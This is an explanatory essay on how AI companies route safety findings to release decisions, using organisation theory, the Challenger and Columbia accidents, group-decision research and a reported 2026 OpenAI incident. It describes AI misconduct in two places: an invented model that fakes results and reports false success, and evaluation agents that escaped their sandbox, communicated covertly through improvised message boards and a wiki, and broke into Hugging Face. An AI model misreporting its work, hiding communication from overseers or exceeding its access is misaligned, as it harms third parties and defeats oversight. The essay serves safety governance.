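# Connecting safety research to company decisions: decision groups, rotation and named responsibility in AI firms

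## What does it take for a safety finding to reach a company decision?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models near the limit of what current methods allow, and sells access to them. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the company runs a very large amount of text and other data through a neural network until the network predicts that material well. In post-training, engineers turn the network into a usable model that follows instructions, writes software and declines certain requests. The company then tests the model for weeks or months, and staff may already be using it for their own work during that time. The company may open the model to a few trusted customers first, switch off some of its abilities, or keep it for internal use.

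Much of safety researchers' work consists of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it gives false answers when the truth would count against it. Researchers also attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), study how models work internally, and monitor models in use. A safety finding is any result of this work that bears on whether a model is dangerous.

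Safety findings should inform a company's strategic decisions about whether to train, use internally, release, delay or restrict a model, and how much to spend on making it safe. Several leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. A framework can set some responses in advance, but not all of them, because researchers keep finding things that no rule covers.

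### One finding, five steps

In an invented case, a company plans to release a model in three weeks, mainly as an agent that repairs software with little supervision. A safety researcher gives it 200 repair jobs, some of them impossible because a file is missing. In 11 runs the model fails, writes a fake result and reports success, so it seems to hide its mistakes.

Someone has to notice the 11 runs, because the model's average score may be excellent despite them. The researcher sees them only because she reads the transcripts, and those transcripts exist only because someone thought the test was worth building and gave her the computing time.

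Someone must also understand the finding, which is hard because it takes both technical and commercial knowledge. Eleven strange transcripts could come from a fault in the testing software, the model's habit of cutting corners, or concealment that will get worse on harder jobs. Customers will also run this model on their own code, where nobody will read the transcripts. The researcher may know only the technical side and the product manager only the commercial side, so that neither understands the whole finding.

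Then the researcher has to pass the finding to her manager, and from there it has to reach whoever can move the release date. Passing a concern to someone with more authority is called escalation. As it moves up, a twelve-page report shrinks to a paragraph and then to a line on a slide, and "apparent fabrication in 11 runs" may become "some reliability issues remain".

Senior leaders weigh the finding against the launch date, waiting customers, a competitor's plans and any evidence that the model is fine. They may properly decide to release the model anyway. They have taken the finding into account if they understand the problem and decide that extra monitoring will contain it, but not if they release the model without ever discussing the finding.

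Finally, someone has to retrain the model, add a check, narrow the release, or record why the risk is acceptable. This step fails if the company decides to fix the problem after launch but assigns nobody to do it.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. A leader may ask for a larger test, and the researcher then has to work out again what the result means. But a failure at any step is enough to lose the finding, so a company with excellent researchers and conscientious leaders can still release the model as if nobody had tested it.

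### Four structures and where they help

An integrated decision team brings together people from several functions, including safety, to make a decision jointly. In the invented case, the head of safety would sit with the heads of product and engineering, and the release would wait for their decision. This should help most with understanding and weighing the finding, since the people who know different parts of it would discuss it together and safety would have a say in the outcome. An advisory group can have the same members and look similar from outside, but it only makes recommendations. Someone else decides, and may do so without responding to them.

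Rotation is the planned movement of people between posts for a fixed period, here between safety research and management. It is meant to help managers understand safety findings and help researchers pass them on. A product leader who once spent a year running evaluations already understands why a fabricated result matters. A researcher back from a year in product knows when leaders actually settle a launch date, which may be well before the meeting officially held to decide it.

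Decision attribution is a written record of who made a decision, on what evidence and over whose objections. It affects how a company weighs a finding and whether it acts on it. If the head of product must sign a page that lists the 11 runs, they are harder to ignore, and a month later everyone can see who promised the repair. Signing doesn't help when a finding never reaches the person who signs, though a leader who expects to sign might start asking whether there are other findings.

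The last structure is the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. Embedded safety staff work in the teams that build the models and report through them. An independent safety function has a reporting line that does not pass through the people whose work it checks. Where the line runs affects whether a researcher notices a problem, because her manager decides which tests she has time to run. It affects whether the finding is passed on even more, because her manager is normally the first person she tells and may also have promised the release date.

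### Why departments drift apart

A company may need these arrangements even if, as in the invented firm, everyone has the same employer and presumably nobody wants a model that fakes its results. The classic explanation is from Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), who argued in *Organization and environment* that dividing a company into departments changes how the people in them think. They called this differentiation. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* reproduces their definition, which openly departs from an older usage in which the word meant only the formal division of labour.

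Lawrence and Lorsch measured differentiation among departments in four respects: managers' goals, how far ahead they look, whether they deal with colleagues formally or informally, and how formal the department's structure is. They defined integration as the quality of collaboration among departments that have to act together. The more departments differ, the harder integration becomes, because their members find it harder to agree on a common plan.

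In *Transcript of an interview with Paul Lawrence*, Lawrence told Blanck in January 1982 that the idea for the study came out of earlier fieldwork on some fifty kinds of blue-collar job, where he saw that management styles differed considerably between markets and technologies. To make this comparison, the two researchers chose industries that differed in uncertainty (how fast the technology and the market changed) and, within each industry, units that performed well or badly. They used questionnaires and long interviews, sat in on managers' meetings, and took economic results from the records. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, their 1967 journal article compared the sales, production and research departments of six industrial organisations. The book drew on the American chemical, food and packaging industries.

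The organisations that did best economically had departments that differed as their surroundings required but still worked together. The sociologist Perrow (1973) put the result more strongly in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, saying that firms performed best when the differences between units were as large as possible, so long as the means of linking them stood half-way between the units. That probably overstates the result, since the amount of difference a firm needed depended on its industry. Still, the half-way position suggests that whoever links safety research to product should be comfortable working in both and belong wholly to neither, which is a fair argument for rotation.

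The result is also evidence against making safety researchers think more like product managers. A researcher who shared the product team's goals and three-week horizon might never have read those 11 transcripts. On this theory, it is better to leave the departments different and work on linking them.

Lawrence and Lorsch's study of plastics and packaging companies is decent evidence that specialised departments need deliberate linking, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The sales, production and research departments all helped to get products to market, and none had the job of stopping one. Lawrence and Lorsch also judged success by economic results, and an AI company could do very well on that measure while selling a model that fakes its work. Lee later found that firms which tied their research units more closely to the rest of the business held more patents and rated themselves as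 more innovative, but these don't measure safety either. The benefit was weaker in industries where secrecy matters most, so frontier AI companies, which guard their methods closely, might gain less than most.

Departments also come to differ in vocabulary. Perrow traces this point to Herbert Simon and James March, who held that people in organisations have limited attention and reasoning power, so they tend to take the first acceptable option, look for answers in familiar places, and change course only when things go badly. An organisation's vocabulary narrows their view further by highlighting some kinds of information and screening out others. Perrow gives the example of snow, which skiers divide into many varieties and Londoners see as one. A safety researcher might describe the 11 runs as fabrication, or as reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task). If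 people at the release meeting have only the word "bug" for the finding, they will give it the same priority as any other bug.

### Coordination has a price

Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, used Simon's account of limited reasoning to explain why organisations take the forms they do. He argued that when a task is predictable, managers can plan it in advance and people can then do their parts. When it is uncertain, people learn things that change what others should do, so they have to share more information as they work. Each manager can handle only so much of it, and past some point simple arrangements stop working.

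A company can respond by reducing the amount of information it needs to move, either by allowing slack, such as later deadlines or larger budgets, or by setting up self-contained units that need little from one another. For example, a spare month in a release plan means that a late finding can still affect the release. The company can also increase how much information it handles, through better systems for sending it upward or direct links between departments. Galbraith ranked the means of coordination roughly from limited ones that take few resources to powerful ones that take many. The right-hand column applies them to the invented case.

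| Means | How it works | The 11 fabricated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Staff follow a procedure written in advance | Fabrication above a set rate blocks release |
| Hierarchy | Managers refer exceptions upward | The researcher tells her manager, who tells the next |
| Goals | Departments work separately towards agreed targets | Product and safety agree a maximum rate before testing |
| Direct contact | Two managers talk to each other | The head of safety calls the head of product |
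| Liaison role | One person maintains the link between two departments | A safety researcher attends the product team's meetings |
| Task force | A temporary group takes on one problem | Five people spend two weeks on the fabrication |
| Permanent team | A standing group handles a recurring problem | A release group considers every model |
| Integrating manager | Someone coordinates full time, with limited formal authority | A release manager chases every open finding |
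| Matrix | One person has two bosses | The researcher answers to both safety and product |

Firms add each of these means to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. Among the best performers that Lawrence and Lorsch studied, the container firms had no new products and used only the first four. The food firms, where new products were 15 percent of the total, added task forces and individual integrators. The plastics firms, where new products were 35 percent, had teams at three levels of management and a whole department for integration. Integrators made up 22 percent of managers in plastics, 17 percent in food and none in containers. A frontier AI company surely resembles the plastics firms more than the container firms, so rules and hierarchy alone will not get its safety findings to the people who make decisions, and the additional links will take up a good deal of senior people's time.

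The matrix deserves some suspicion because people who formally have two bosses tend to answer mainly to one, usually the one who assigns their daily tasks, controls the budget and judges their performance. A researcher who formally also reports to the head of safety may, for most purposes, be part of the product team.

Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguished uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where the same information supports several conflicting readings. They concluded that a major problem for managers is lack of clarity rather than lack of data. The 11 runs are an example. A dashboard could show leaders the number every morning without helping them decide whether it means a software fault or concealment. To decide, they probably need to debate the readings with the person who read the transcripts.

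A new structure does not guarantee new behaviour. In the 1950s Lawrence followed a supermarket chain that was shifting decisions from its district managers to its store managers. He told Blanck that he sat in on their conversations and recorded who spoke and for how long. The company had trained, coached and evaluated the district managers to make the change work. Some of them did change, but others said they fully supported it and still did ninety percent of the talking. Perrow similarly concluded from the wider literature that altering the formal structure may be the quickest and cheapest way to change an organisation, but is unlikely to be enough by itself. A company that gives its head of safety a seat in the release meeting might therefore record who speaks there and for how long.

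### Closeness and distance

Most of this theory favours having safety researchers work alongside engineers. An embedded researcher hears about a release in the week the team plans it. She knows which logs to read, and she can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Engineers who work with her every day are more likely to believe her when she says that 11 runs matter.

But those runs threaten the launch, and the manager who promised the launch also sets the researcher's pay. Even if nobody tells her to keep quiet, she may come to see the problem as her colleagues do, as one more defect in a mostly good product. A researcher in an independent function can object without risking her promotion, and other industries have tested how much that protection helps. But she may learn of the model late, test a version the team has already replaced, and send a report that the engineers dismiss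 because she missed something everyone on the team knows.

Lawrence and Lorsch cannot settle this, since no department in their study had the job of checking another. Companies can try to have some of both by seating a researcher with the product team while someone else decides her pay, or by giving an independent function a place in the integrated decision team. But a head of safety who has voted for a release as part of that team is badly placed to object to it a month later.

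## Why do technical warnings fail to reach the people who decide?

Suppose five people stand between the researcher who found the 11 fabricated results and the leader who can move the release date, and each passes on a warning intact 90 percent of the time (a figure invented for illustration). About 59 percent of warnings (0.9⁵) would reach the leader intact. The other four in ten would be lost or distorted, even though everyone in the chain is fairly reliable. If each person passed on only 80 percent intact, about a third would arrive intact.

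The 59 percent figure assumes that each person fails independently of the others, which is probably untrue in a real company. Five managers who share a launch date will tend to lose the same warnings. More than 59 percent of warnings may then get through on average, while the most unwelcome findings get through much less often.

### How a warning loses force

People dislike passing on bad news even when it has nothing to do with them. Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, students learned that another participant should phone home, and that the news waiting there was either good or bad. Students who knew the news was bad were more likely than the others to tell him only to call, without saying what kind of news it was.

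These students told the truth but left out the important part, much as "some reliability issues remain" is true but omits that 11 results were fabricated. The effect could well be stronger inside a company, because the students had nothing to lose, while an employee's bad news may annoy the person who sets her pay. But finding problems is a safety researcher's job, so she may not mind reporting them. The reluctance is more likely to start with her manager, who has to raise the problem in a meeting about something else.

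Warnings also lose detail even when people are willing to report bad news. Each manager covers more subjects than the one below but has no more time, so they have to shorten what they pass on. Herbert Simon and James March called one result uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on their conclusions without the evidence. A leader who reads that some reliability issues remain can't tell whether the manager below studied all 11 transcripts or none.

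In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of labour, layers of management and specialist language can keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, a safety researcher's transcripts might sit in a folder that the whole company can open, but they won't inform the release decision if nobody in the meeting knows the folder exists.

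Vaughan's better-known idea, the normalization of deviance, concerns people who do see the warning. Engineers get a result their design did not allow for, study it, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and carry on. When nothing goes wrong, they come to expect such results and judge the next one against that new standard. In the invented case, the previous model might have faked 4 results in 200 and caused no trouble after release. Eleven would then look only slightly worse than what the company had already accepted.

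The effect of a warning also depends on who bears the burden of proof. With three weeks to go, neither the researcher nor the product manager can prove whether the model is concealing its failures. The same 11 transcripts favour release if the rule is to go ahead unless someone shows the release to be dangerous, and delay if the rule is to wait until someone shows it to be safe. Companies often choose between these rules without noticing, by announcing a date.

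Reluctance, summaries and structural secrecy mostly keep warnings from reaching leaders, while normalization of deviance and the burden of proof mostly affect how leaders weigh the warnings they receive. The space shuttle accidents involved both kinds of failure, and the investigators documented who said what in unusual detail.

### Challenger, 1986

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and rubber stiffens in the cold. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Marshall answered to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and they answered to the NASA headquarters officials who gave the final go-ahead.

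The forecast for the morning of the space shuttle Challenger's launch was colder than for any earlier shuttle flight. According to the presidential commission's *Report to the President* (1986), engineers at Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, held a teleconference from Utah the evening before with managers at NASA's Marshall center and at the launch site in Florida. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained why cold might stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing in time. Their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest flight so far, which had also shown the worst leakage past a ring.

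The Marshall managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

During the break, Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled the managers but not the engineers. Thiokol then came back on the line and recommended launch, and one of its vice-presidents confirmed this in a signed page. The page gave the company's conclusion and reasons but did not mention that Thiokol's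 engineers still disagreed.

Boisjoly told the commission that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary flight review the contractor had to show that the booster was ready, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't. They could not do this with the evidence they presented. Their charts concentrated on flights with damage, and one of those flights had leaked at 75°F, which made temperature look like a poor explanation. The commission later counted all the flights and found heat damage to the rings in four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and in every launch below 61°F. Thiokol and NASA already held the records needed for that comparison, which might have changed the outcome.

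Managers at Marshall heard this warning at length from the people who understood it best, but were not persuaded. They did not pass it on to the next level up. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager from Houston, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Reinartz later explained that he saw no need to, since the responsible parties had discussed the concern and agreed. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of Thiokol's first recommendation or of the engineers' continuing opposition.

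Vaughan traced the decision back to the second shuttle flight, in 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design assumed would not happen. They measured the damage, calculated that the ring would have sealed with even more of it, and flew again. By 1986 both NASA and Thiokol had years of documents classing erosion as an acceptable risk, so on Vaughan's reading Mulloy was following procedure when he demanded better evidence for a sudden change of mind. She rejected the common view that managers under schedule pressure broke the rules and gambled that night. Her account explains the years before the teleconference well, but it is less convincing about the thirty minutes in which Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers without any new data.

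### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell from the film whether it had damaged the wing. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (*Report*, volume 1, 2003) traced three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit. The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a shuttle manager on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked the programme's head of systems integration. The same day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the debris strike, emailed his own engineering management to ask whether NASA could beg for outside help.

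Two of these requests led managers to contact defence staff, who had begun to respond when Linda Ham, the chair of the mission management team, ended the effort on 22 January. Ham had asked several senior colleagues whether they had a requirement for pictures, and none did, but she had not asked the team assessing the strike. Rocha's email had gone up through the engineering department, which did not run the mission. By the time the question reached Ham, it no longer included who was asking or why.

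The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal. They believed they now had to show a mandatory need for the pictures. They could hardly show this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

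Without pictures, the team estimated the damage using a model built from tests with much smaller debris. One of its slides had a reassuring title about how cautious the test data were. The slide listed the volume of the foam, about 1,920 cubic inches, and of the test pieces, 3 cubic inches, at the bottom in the smallest type. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, analysed the slide for the board and pointed out that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests. On 24 January a manager who had heard the team's briefing summarised it for Ham's meeting. He reported that the strike did not threaten the flight, but left out most of the engineers' uncertainty.

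Managers were also ready to believe him. The shuttle's design rules allowed no debris to hit it, yet the board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Managers had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. Ham had also remarked on 21 January that there was little anyone could do about it during the mission, and a leader who believes that has little reason to seek more information. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. NASA analysts working for the board later judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, at great risk, if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

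Columbia is harder to classify than Challenger because the warning reached the decision-maker only in part. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, knew about the foam strike, but nobody told her that the engineers assessing it thought they couldn't do so properly without pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Among other changes, NASA later set up an independent technical authority, which gave engineers their own way to raise concerns with senior management.

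### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) briefly describes what the company's staff knew beforehand, but it leaves out a June alert mentioned in the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

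| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been disallowed internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | Staff responding to a security alert | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
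| 5 July | Leaders handling a new incident after an outage | Someone or something had taken over an internal software service; they did not grasp that agents were communicating, or what it meant | Staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
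| 19–20 July | Staff responding to another alert | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The agents had set up a new message board by 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, and the main break-in ran from 11 to 13 July.

At least two groups of employees had therefore seen the message board before the leaders responsible for the July response knew it existed. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, confirmed in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The case of the June responders is the more surprising one because they were already handling a security alert, yet only eight days later the leaders of a security response did not know what they had found.

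Structural secrecy fits this well. In May the activity looked like odd model behaviour, and in July like compromised software. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that it believed it had fixed the problem when it resumed training. It had in a narrow sense, since staff had closed the security holes they knew about, and rebuilding the service had wiped the message board as a side effect. But the agents still tended to look for ways to communicate, and leaders who did not know this had no reason to ask whether it would happen again. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

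There are also signs of the other mechanisms, but the evidence is thinner. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran many evaluations at once, which produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. That sounds like normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat an escape as a type of bug with a standard fix. But one employee's remark can't establish how the people on call in June were thinking.

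OpenAI has left the most useful details out of both accounts. It has not identified the team that noticed the activity in May or said whether that team told anyone. Nor has it given a reason for the advice on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, or named whoever approved the restart. When WIRED asked why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not alerted senior security staff, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. OpenAI wrote in its public summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have".

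Outside investigators could not examine the May sighting because it fell before the period they were able to review. OpenAI brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, mainly to study how the agents behaved. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the researchers had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower period that began on 7 July.

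OpenAI's agents had also spent roughly two months using a German programming wiki as a message board, which raises the same question about who knew. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees had told Reuters they knew about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees but did not disclose what it had known about the wiki or when.

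The warnings above apparently never reached top management, but another one did. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

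The reporters saw the messages, so this account doesn't depend on memory alone, although the claim that nothing changed comes from the two employees. Their warning was also general. They did not report that agents were already communicating, and executives might have responded differently to a specific case. But the employees were right to ask for better monitoring. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

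### Choosing the remedy

If warnings get lost on the way up, a company can shorten the route or add another one. In the illustration at the start, cutting the five relays to two raises the chance that a warning arrives from 59 to 81 percent. Keeping the five and adding a second, independent chain of the same length raises it to 83 percent. A second chain that runs through managers working toward the same launch date would add much less. Rocha's unsent email suggests that staff also need to know they are allowed to use the second route.

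Delivering more warnings doesn't help if leaders hear them and go ahead anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders act on one in five of the warnings they receive. If 59 percent of warnings arrive, leaders act on about 12 percent of all warnings, and perfect delivery would raise that only to 20 percent. Marshall heard the warning from Thiokol's engineers. The engineers needed a rule that doubt meant delay, or someone in the room with the power to stop the launch and no stake in the schedule. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o although some testers had said that something seemed off.

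After the breach, OpenAI changed how warnings are delivered and who bears the burden of proof. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe automated alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Uncertainty then counts in favour of stopping, as Boisjoly thought it did before a shuttle launch.

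Such a rule is much easier to accept for an evaluation than for a product. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time, while delaying a release by mistake can lose a company months of sales. Somebody will have doubts about nearly every release, just as somebody probably did about nearly every shuttle flight, and a company that stopped for all of them would ship almost nothing. If every concern goes to the top, leaders who receive two hundred warnings a week will soon start skimming them, so part of a middle manager's job is to filter them.

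It is also hard to tell afterwards which kind of failure occurred. Leaders who ignored a warning have a motive to remember that it never reached them, and the person who gave it may remember being clearer than she was. OpenAI's new escalation rules would address the May sighting if the team that made the sighting didn't know whom to tell. If the team told someone who decided it could wait, the rules on stopping matter more. OpenAI presumably knows which happened, but outsiders can't yet judge whether it has fixed the right problem.

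## Do cross-functional groups make better decisions?

A company could do without the chain of managers by putting the researcher who read the 11 transcripts in the same room as the people who set the release date. People from different departments know different things, so together they may reach a conclusion that none of them could have reached alone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives examples in *DOD Teaming Practices Not Achieving Potential Results* (2001). On one team at the machinery maker Caterpillar, the designers wanted very large gears to drive a vehicle's rear wheels. Only an experienced production engineer saw the problem, which was that no manufacturer made gears that size. The designers switched to existing gears and saved a good deal of time.

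The engineer mentioned what he knew, and his colleagues changed their minds. Psychologists have found that groups often fail at both.

### What people leave unsaid

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, four of which counted against him. Candidate A had eight facts in his favour, while B and C had four each. The remaining facts were neutral.

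In some groups, every student read the complete profiles. In others, the experimenters divided the facts so that each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. The four students still had all the facts between them, and the instructions warned them that other members might have different information.

A was chosen by 83 percent of the 18 groups with full information, but by only 18 percent of the 38 groups that reached a decision with scattered information. Psychologists call this scattering of information a hidden profile, because people can see which option is best only by combining what they know. Discussion did little to reveal the best option. In the groups where the scattered facts most favoured B, the share of students who preferred him rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent afterwards. The students also remembered more of the winner's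 good points after talking, but no more of his bad ones.

Stasser and Titus had predicted this for two reasons. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so they leave out what counts against it.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, a very large difference of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

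Conflicting interests do not seem to be the main reason groups choose badly. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, all members had the same preferences and earned money for good choices, yet most groups still chose the worse option. A company therefore can't assume its groups will make safe decisions just because all its staff want a safe model.

The problem may be smaller in a real release group than in the laboratory. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their students had to work from memory, and no student was the recognised expert on anything. A head of safety can bring the transcripts to the meeting, and the others know that safety is her area of expertise. But the students had no launch date to defend, and that pressure could make the problem worse in a release group.

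### Three people and a release

Suppose the heads of safety, engineering and product meet to decide whether to release the hypothetical software-repair model. All three know that its average score is the company's best yet, that customers are waiting, and that the previous model caused no trouble. Each also knows two facts that favour waiting.

| Member | Facts that only this person knows |
|---|---|
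| Head of safety | The model faked 11 results; it did so more often on longer jobs |
| Head of engineering | The automatic checks caught none of the fakes; a repair would take two weeks |
| Head of product | The largest customers will run the model overnight with nobody watching; none of them needs it for another month |

If all nine facts carry equal weight, the group as a whole has three reasons to release and six to wait. But each member arrives knowing three reasons to release and only two to wait. A vote at the start of the meeting would be unanimous for release, which is the wrong answer.

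Discussion may not change this. Suppose each member, already inclined to release, has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any favourable fact they know and a 20 percent chance of mentioning any unfavourable one. All three members know each favourable fact, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Only one member knows each unfavourable fact, so its chance of coming up is 20 percent. On average the group hears 2.4 of the three reasons to release and 1.2 of the six reasons to wait. It therefore hears twice as many reasons to release as to wait, the reverse of the actual ratio.

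Four of the six unfavourable facts are new to each member, and she hears 0.8 of these on average. She has to hear at least two before she knows more reasons to wait than to release, and the chance of that is only 18 percent. She most likely leaves still in favour of release, and more confident because two colleagues agreed with her.

The simplest correction is for all three members to write down, before the meeting, every fact they know that counts against release. The chair then reads out the lists before anyone gives an opinion. If this raises each unfavourable fact's chance of being mentioned from 20 to 60 percent, each member on average hears 2.4 new ones and ends with 4.4 reasons to wait and three to release. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, offers some evidence for this approach: people who try to recall relevant information before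 a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

The chair should also limit discussion of what everyone already knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A longer meeting may therefore not lead to a better decision if people spend the extra time repeating shared facts, such as the average score.

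The wording of the question may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart suggested that groups overlook less information when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. "Is the model hiding its failures?" has such an answer, at least in principle. If the question is instead "Are we comfortable with this release?", which has no such answer, people can respond without looking for anything they don't already know.

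Groups often choose badly even when members share all the facts, because people discount new information that contradicts their initial preference. Later experiments suggest that this alone would cause almost half of groups to miss the best option. It therefore helps to collect the facts before anyone takes a position, although in a real company the head of product may have promised a release date months earlier.

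### Teams that can decide and teams that can't

Most research outside the laboratory tests whether firms whose departments work closely together launch more successful products. Troy, Hirunyawipada and Paswan combined such studies in a 2008 meta-analysis. They found that results varied widely and concluded that the benefit of integrating departments depends on the conditions around it.

GAO examined one such condition, the team's authority to make decisions. In 1995 the US Defense Department adopted integrated product teams, which had become popular in industry. These teams bring together the designers, manufacturing engineers, testers and finance staff a product needs, and have the authority to make decisions about it. GAO studied three companies known for using such teams well, one defence programme that was meeting its goals, and four that were in trouble. It examined 18 teams in detail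 and held more than 100 interviews.

The successful defence programme was developing an armoured vehicle to carry marines from ship to shore. The team responsible for its gun was required to keep the targeting system calibrated for several days, which the engineers expected to be costly. The users' representative on the team knew that gun crews calibrated the system before every mission anyway. After consulting one outside group, the team cut the requirement to one day. The decision took a week, and programme staff estimated that it would have taken six months without the team.

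In one of the troubled programmes, a team learned that its weapon system could meet a performance requirement only if it were made heavier, which meant the armed services would need more vehicles to carry it. The team had no authority to change the requirement. It spent six months exchanging information with six other teams, the contractor and three armed services before the programme's managers accepted the extra weight.

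GAO looked at 12 teams in the four troubled programmes. Seven had no responsibility for day-to-day product decisions or for delivering a product. The other five believed they had this responsibility but lacked people from important areas such as cost and testing. Officials told GAO that one team did include cost and testing staff. When GAO met those staff, some had not attended for a long time and others did not know the team existed.

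Another case in the report is closer to a safety finding. A team member noticed a possible technical problem and proposed changing the weapon's design, but the team could not require the change because the contractor had the final say. The contractor refused and went ahead, and the eventual users found the design unacceptable.

All four programmes with effective teams were meeting or beating their targets. The other four were late, one of them by four years, and had technical problems. The comparison is limited because GAO chose the companies for their success with teams, and most of the defence programmes because they were in difficulty. Companies and the military also face different pressures, since a defence programme has to protect its funding for many years. GAO acknowledged that it could not easily show that weak teams had caused the problems.

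The later history of the Marine Corps amphibious vehicle is a further reason for caution. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) still described the programme as an early leader in integrated teams, but the programme's cost had risen by 45 percent since December 2000, to $12.6 billion. The schedule had grown by four years, and officials had cut the reliability requirement from 70 hours of continuous operation to 43.5. These problems arose partly because the programme had allowed too little time to test the design before building the next set of prototypes. The vehicle never entered service. According to GAO's *Case Study 28* (2015), the programme ended in 2011, after spending $3.7 billion, over doubts about whether it was affordable.

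The teams may still have made good decisions about the gun, but quick, well-informed choices about parts of a vehicle could not make up for a schedule too short for the whole vehicle. Similarly, an AI company's release group might handle every finding sensibly and still have too few weeks for testing if someone else had set the release date.

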